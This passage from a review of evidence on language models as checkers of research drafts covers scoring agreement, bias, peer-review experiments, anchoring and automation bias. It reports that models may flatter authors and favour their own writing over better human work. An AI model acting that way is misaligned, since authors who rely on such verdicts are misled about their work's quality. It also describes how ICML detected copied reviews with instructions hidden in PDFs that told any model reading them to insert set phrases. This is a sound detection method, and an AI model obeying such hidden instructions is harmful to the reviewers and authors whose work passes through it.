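| Results | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Clarity | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Impact | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Wider applicability | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Average of all seven criteria | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The first column uses a slightly different formula from the others, so only the large differences are worth interpreting. Models agreed with people moderately well on whether an abstract described its results clearly. They agreed with people much less on whether the work mattered, but they agreed with one another about that. An author who asks three models whether a finding is important may therefore get three similar answers and mistake them for independent support.

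On average, ChatGPT scored the abstracts 0.24 points higher than people did, Gemini 0.42 higher and Claude 0.02 lower. These averages can hide large errors in both directions. For 95% of the abstracts, ChatGPT's score was between about one point below the people's average and one and a half points above it, a wide range on a scale with only five values.

### Judging one's own work

Sycophancy may lead a model to judge work more leniently when the user wrote it. Experiments that isolate this effect in a research setting are hard to find. Testers could run a simple one by giving a model the same flawed draft many times, describing it as the user's own work in half of the requests and as a stranger's in the other half, and then comparing the verdicts.

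Most of the available evidence concerns leniency toward papers in general. Alharbi's audit found inflated scores, and GPT-5 was more generous than human reviewers in the test by Fichtl and colleagues. In those tests, the person asking had no stake in the paper. Any tendency to please an author would add to this leniency and make a favourable verdict even weaker evidence.

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on this 42% of the time. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, or about three more correct choices. This bias toward the request is different from flattery, but it could have a similar effect on an author. A psychologist who asks whether a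 design suits the research question may get a favourable answer that doesn't mention that the question itself is a poor one.

A model may also favour its own writing. The clearest evidence from research work is Epoch's November test, in which Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An author who asks a model whether its rewrite of a paragraph is better than the original should expect the same problem.

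Better models may not fix this bias. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce it and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), though their test was not about research. *TASTE* can't measure the bias because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

The bias is harder to avoid when author and model have written a draft together. Even a model with no preference for its own style may accept an argument for the same mistaken reason that led it to propose the argument. It is sensible to ask another company's model for a verdict, in a new conversation that does not reveal who wrote the draft. This removes the most obvious sources of bias, but the scores for abstracts suggest that the second model may still share much of the first one's taste.

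### Experts disagree too

People who trust models more can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that expert reviewers often disagree, so nobody should expect a model to agree with an expert more often than another expert would. Anthropic also acknowledges in its summary of *TASTE* that disagreement among people makes the correct answer unclear. Measures other than expert agreement have problems too. *TastyBench* (2025) found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's value.

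Some direct comparisons with human reviewers favour the models. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report early results from the medical journal *BMJ*. An experienced editor rated 10 reviews by people and 25 by models from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying a paper's strengths and weaknesses, while the people averaged 2.70. The reviews covered only five papers. Because the editor was rating the quality of the reviews, a well-argued but mistaken verdict could still have scored well.

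The reply is strongest for the Unjournal results. GPT-5 Pro's ranking agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Its failure to raise some of their concerns is less serious than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues found that human reviewers also leave out most of one another's criticisms. The bunched ratings might be a sensible response to uncertainty, but they are still a weakness for authors because they make it hard to distinguish a hopeless paper from a decent one.

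The reply also weakens the finding that models ask less valuable questions about politics, since Hall and Myers' human graders did not agree about what made a question valuable. It is unclear how well the reply applies to the abstracts, because Liu and colleagues calculated agreement among the models and between models and people, but not between the two people who scored each abstract. If those two rarely agreed about impact, no model could have agreed closely with both. But their disagreement would not explain why Gemini did so much worse than Claude, since both models were compared with the same reviewers.

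*TASTE* largely withstands this objection, because its 77% figure measures how often experts agree with one another. But that figure covers only clear cases. Across all first judgements of proposals that answered the same question, researchers agreed just 53% of the time, and discussion did not raise that rate. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and these were fewer than one in five of the judgements made after discussion. The test therefore shows that experts recognise some large differences in quality that models miss, but not that an expert's view of two similar proposals is worth more than a model's.

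Disagreement among experts doesn't explain some failures. Any expert would count GPT-6 Astra's empty answers as a fault in the experiment. In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. An author can test for this by asking a model to compare two versions of a study plan, then asking again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the model then prefers the other version, its answers don't show which plan is better.

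## What relying on a model does to the researcher's judgement

A model's report can also change how its reader judges the work. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output, or its silence, where one's own examination would have led to a better judgement. A psychologist who has just received a report on a draft could over-rely on it in several ways:

- accept a wrong warning and change an analysis that was correct
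- take the absence of a warning about the statistics as a sign that they are sound
- reread only the passages that the model mentioned
- stop practising the search for errors and gradually get worse at it

Most direct measurements come from studies of doctors. Some experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong advice and counted how often they followed it, and two studies looked at whether doctors got worse at a task after using AI for it. The best evidence on whether using a model narrows attention comes from four policy experts analysing interviews, which is a research task. None of these studies measured how people react when a model fails to flag a real problem. Two very large experiments involved researchers, but as reviewers of other people's papers, and neither planted errors in the model's output.

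### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using language models and let the others use them for help with understanding and wording, but not with judgement. Authors could insist on the ban, and reviewers could state a preference. Kim and colleagues randomised only the papers and reviewers for which either policy was acceptable.

The researchers randomized both papers and reviewers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban reviewed these papers, while the other 15,191 could have reviewers under both policies. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

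| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper: permissive reviewers minus banned reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

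Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy, and length was the only measure that differed clearly in both comparisons. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated reviews slightly higher in quality for papers under the permissive policy. About half of that difference disappeared when the team adjusted for length, and the team found no difference in quality when it compared reviews of the same paper.

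These results don't establish that models leave reviewers' judgement unchanged, because the experiment measured the effect of a policy and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 8.5% reported not using one, and 36.5% reported using one in a way the policy explicitly barred, for example to brainstorm criticisms. Both groups therefore contained users and non-users, so the difference between them understates any effect of using a model.

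The size of this problem depends on how much the policy changed behaviour. Self-reported use differed by 69 percentage points (91.5% against 22.5%). If the policy affected scores only through use, dividing the difference in scores by 0.69 roughly estimates the effect of use. The 95% confidence interval for the within-paper difference in scores is −0.067 to 0.071, so use would have changed the average score by no more than about 0.1 points either way.

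However, people may not admit to breaking a rule, and the survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had caught doing so. A detector of AI-written text classed 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. That gap is only about 13 percentage points, and dividing by 0.13 would allow an effect of about half a point. The detector also measures model use poorly, since it can misclassify polished human writing as AI-written and can't detect whether a reviewer used a model to understand the paper.

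The experiment would not have tested model checks even if every reviewer had followed the rules, because the permissive policy barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's weaknesses, which is what authors ask for. It also compared average scores without establishing which scores were right.

The survey suggests that people are poor judges of how a model affects them. Among reviewers who used one, 57.2% said it made them more confident in their evaluations, yet average confidence was almost the same under both policies. Most (83.7%) said they read and verified the model's output very or extremely carefully, but one admitted they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

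The organisers also tested for copying by hiding instructions in the PDFs that told any model reading the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. The test flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban and 2.9% of roughly 34,000 under the permissive policy. The flagged reviews probably contained a model's wording. These are low estimates of copying, because reviewers could remove the phrases and some models may have ignored the instructions.

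### AI feedback on a reviewer's own writing

An experiment at ICLR 2025 was closer to a model check in one respect, because the AI commented on something the recipient had written. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The system pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

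Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the system gave no feedback on 2,692 selected reviews that it classed as already good. But even if nobody changed any of the selected reviews that received no feedback, reviewers would still have revised 22.4% of all selected reviews, so the feedback clearly prompted many revisions.

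Most of the revisions seem to have improved the text. Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare 100 revised reviews, all by writers who had adopted most of the suggestions, with the originals. Without knowing which was which, the researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But neither the average change in scores nor the papers' acceptance rate (32.3% with feedback, 30.8% without) differed significantly between the groups.

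Reviewers adopted fewer than a fifth of the 69,836 suggestions, so they did not accept them blindly. It is unknown whether they picked the right ones.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. Twenty-nine had revised their reviews, mostly by adding detail or making the wording clearer. "Some language changes, but not my decisions", one wrote. Others found the feedback too generic to use. One reviewer had asked for an additional experiment and explained why, and the AI then advised him to ask the authors why they had not done it.

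More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have recognised weak suggestions or been too sure of themselves, but the survey doesn't show which. The respondents were probably more engaged than most reviewers, since they revised at about twice the rate in the full experiment.

### How a first suggestion shapes later judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements toward it, even when people are free to ignore it. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) looked for anchoring in four policy experts who were given suggestions from a version of GPT-4 as they analysed interviews about AI policy in India.

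In the first stage, the experts listed the topics that came up in the interviews. Two of them worked without a model and found 14 and 21 topics, for a total of 27 different topics. The model gave the other two a list of 22 topics. They mostly grouped or deleted these and added few of their own, which left them with 14 and 12 topics. They then agreed on a joint list of 12.

All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear on the model's list in any form. The most common of the five in the interviews was advocacy by civil society groups.

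In the second stage, each expert labelled the paragraphs of one transcript without help and those of another while seeing the model's labels. Seeing the labels more than doubled the experts' speed, from 96 to 225 words a minute. It also raised the share of the model's labels they agreed with from 44.0% to 71.4%.

Some of that increase may be real improvement, because a label can remind an expert of a topic they overlooked. Four people are also too few to rule out personal differences as a cause, particularly in the first stage, which compared one pair with another. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen with a model check. A psychologist who receives eight ethical concerns from a model may spend an hour sorting them and not look for any that the model missed.

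The effect could also add up across a field. The extra similarity that Baumann and colleagues found among AI-generated reviews appeared in all 21 subject areas of ICLR 2026 and was larger when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. If most authors in a field check their drafts with the same few models, they may all fix certain kinds of faults and overlook certain others.

### When the advice is wrong

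*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

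*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested a language model and found a smaller effect. Trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the model's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among newer trainees but held steady among advanced ones.

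Biased AI recommendations may mislead people even when they come with explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Those experiments mostly showed people an AI's opinion along with the case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. With the model's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

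In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these. Nearly all of those switches happened when they thought a source supported the model:

- They switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged at least one source to be supportive.
- They switched in 2 of the 25 cases where they judged none to be.

The numbers are small, and the team did not randomise which answers had supportive sources. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The result still matters for research, because a warning that quotes the draft or cites a paper looks better founded than one that does neither.

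The physicians also made the opposite mistake. In 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, they did not adopt its answer. Distrusting everything is no solution, because an author who dismisses a correct warning about a proof may lose more than one who wastes an afternoon on a false warning.

Better models could make over-reliance worse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, argues that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them. Suppose a checker gives a researcher 100 warnings, 20 of them false. The researcher has learned to distrust it, so they examine every warning, reject 18 of the false ones and make two wrong changes. If a better checker gives 100 warnings with only five false, and the researcher accepts them all, they make five wrong changes.

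How much of this applies to authors is uncertain. The doctors were choosing between set options in artificial cases, whereas an author can spend a day on a disputed lemma and ask a co-author. Authors also know their drafts better than the doctors knew cases they had just read. But many authors run a check the night before a deadline, when they have little time to study the lemma or consult a co-author.

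### Trust in a model's ethical advice

Wrong advice about ethics is harder to expose because there is often no calculation to redo, so whether a researcher accepts it may depend more on trust. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) studied this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. They compared replies by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with replies by GPT-4, which was given one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style.

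A pilot study included 187 people, among them business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy. Those asked to choose between the replies without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups.

| What people saw | Share preferring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both replies, with their sources named | 53.2% |
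| Both replies, with no sources named | 46.3% |

The last two groups answered essentially the same question about the same replies, so naming the source raised the preference for the human by about seven percentage points. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because some of it may come from a change of question. The first group imagined having the dilemma and chose either a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT as their adviser. The second group said which of two written replies would be more useful to the reader.

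Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's resistance to AI advice weakens once they see how good it is. But nobody in the experiment received deliberately bad advice, and people rated how useful the advice was, not whether it was right. The results show that a well-written reply can overcome reluctance, but not that people would spot a poor one. The experiment also used everyday dilemmas, while in research ethics the answer often depends on local rules and details of the study. A psychologist who doubts that a model can say anything useful about consent may stop doubting after one persuasive paragraph, even if it is wrong.

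### Whether skill fades

Hey and colleagues worry that researchers, especially junior ones, may reflect less on ethics if a model does some of the analysis. But they consider the risk low because most researchers in their field already reflect so little.

Their reply is convincing for an established researcher who would otherwise not think about ethics at all. It is weaker for the junior researchers they have in mind, who may still be learning to do so. A doctoral student who always starts from a model's list could fail to develop that skill, which is a harm even though the student never had it. The reply also does not apply to technical checking, because most researchers practise it constantly and so have a skill to lose.

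The most closely related measurements come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers recorded how often 13 doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more before, during and after a period of AI use, over 5,013 examinations.

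| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any. The trial could have missed a moderate change, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

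The Norwegian result is also a reason not to treat authors' praise for a checker as evidence that they learned from it. Most authors who tried Google's PAT said it had educational value, but a tool can improve people's work while they use it without making them better at working unaided.

Unlike spotting polyps, which doctors do many times a week, judging a study plan is not a visual task and is done less often. Researchers could directly test how relying on a model affects judgement by giving half of a group of doctoral students an ethics checker for a year, then asking all the students to assess new plans without it. No direct evidence from researchers yet supports either Hey and colleagues' worry or their reply.

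### Remedies compared

The remedy with the strongest evidence is a second rating of the model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Physicians in the treatment group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the reminder and the ratings together, so it can't show which one helped.

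None of these studies tested a remedy on researchers who were checking their own drafts.

| Remedy | Which harm it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating from other models | Accepting wrong warnings | Randomised trial with physicians |
| Writing one's own list first | Looking only where the model looked | Indirect, from physicians and policy experts |
| Checking each warning against the text | Accepting wrong warnings | Indirect; untested as a remedy in these studies |
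| Testing the checker with seeded errors | Reading silence as clearance | Untested as a remedy in these studies |

There is little evidence that it matters whether researchers write their own list before or after consulting a model, though writing it first seems sensible. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so people can benefit from AI without going first. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians had all committed to an answer first, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

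The better argument for listing one's own concerns before reading a model's report comes from Choi and colleagues' experiment, in which experts who worked without a model's list found topics that the model had missed. A psychologist who writes down five worries before opening the report will still have them afterwards, including any they would not have thought of after reading it. Some ICML reviewers recommended the same order for reviewing, based on experience rather than a test.

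An author can check each warning by finding the passage, redoing the calculation or opening the cited paper before changing anything, and it is hard to see how they could handle false alarms otherwise. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians did examine the sources, and wrong answers still misled them when the sources appeared to fit. It may be better to look for evidence against the warning as well, such as a definition elsewhere in the draft that makes the disputed step correct. Checking warnings does not address problems the model failed to mention.

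An author might ask another model to do this checking, as in the physicians' trial. But in Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* papers, an AI judge working in one long conversation tended to carry an early verdict over to later criticisms of the same paper. It rated three similar concerns about replication as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while experts rated them only marginally significant. Starting a new conversation for each warning should avoid this, though the author would have to supply the draft every time.

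Authors can plant errors in a copy of a draft to learn how much to trust a checker when it reports no problems. A psychologist, for example, could introduce five mistakes, such as reversing a result in the abstract, changing the sample size and deleting a sentence about consent. If the checker misses the reversed result, its failure to flag anything in the real abstract is weak evidence that the abstract is correct.

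Success is less informative, because even if the checker finds all five planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on errors of that kind extends down to 48%. It may also do worse on errors the psychologist would never think to plant. The test could still work like the accuracy reminder in the physicians' trial, by giving the author a realistic idea of the tool before they read its report on the real draft. The copy with the planted errors needs a clearly different file name so that nobody submits it by mistake.
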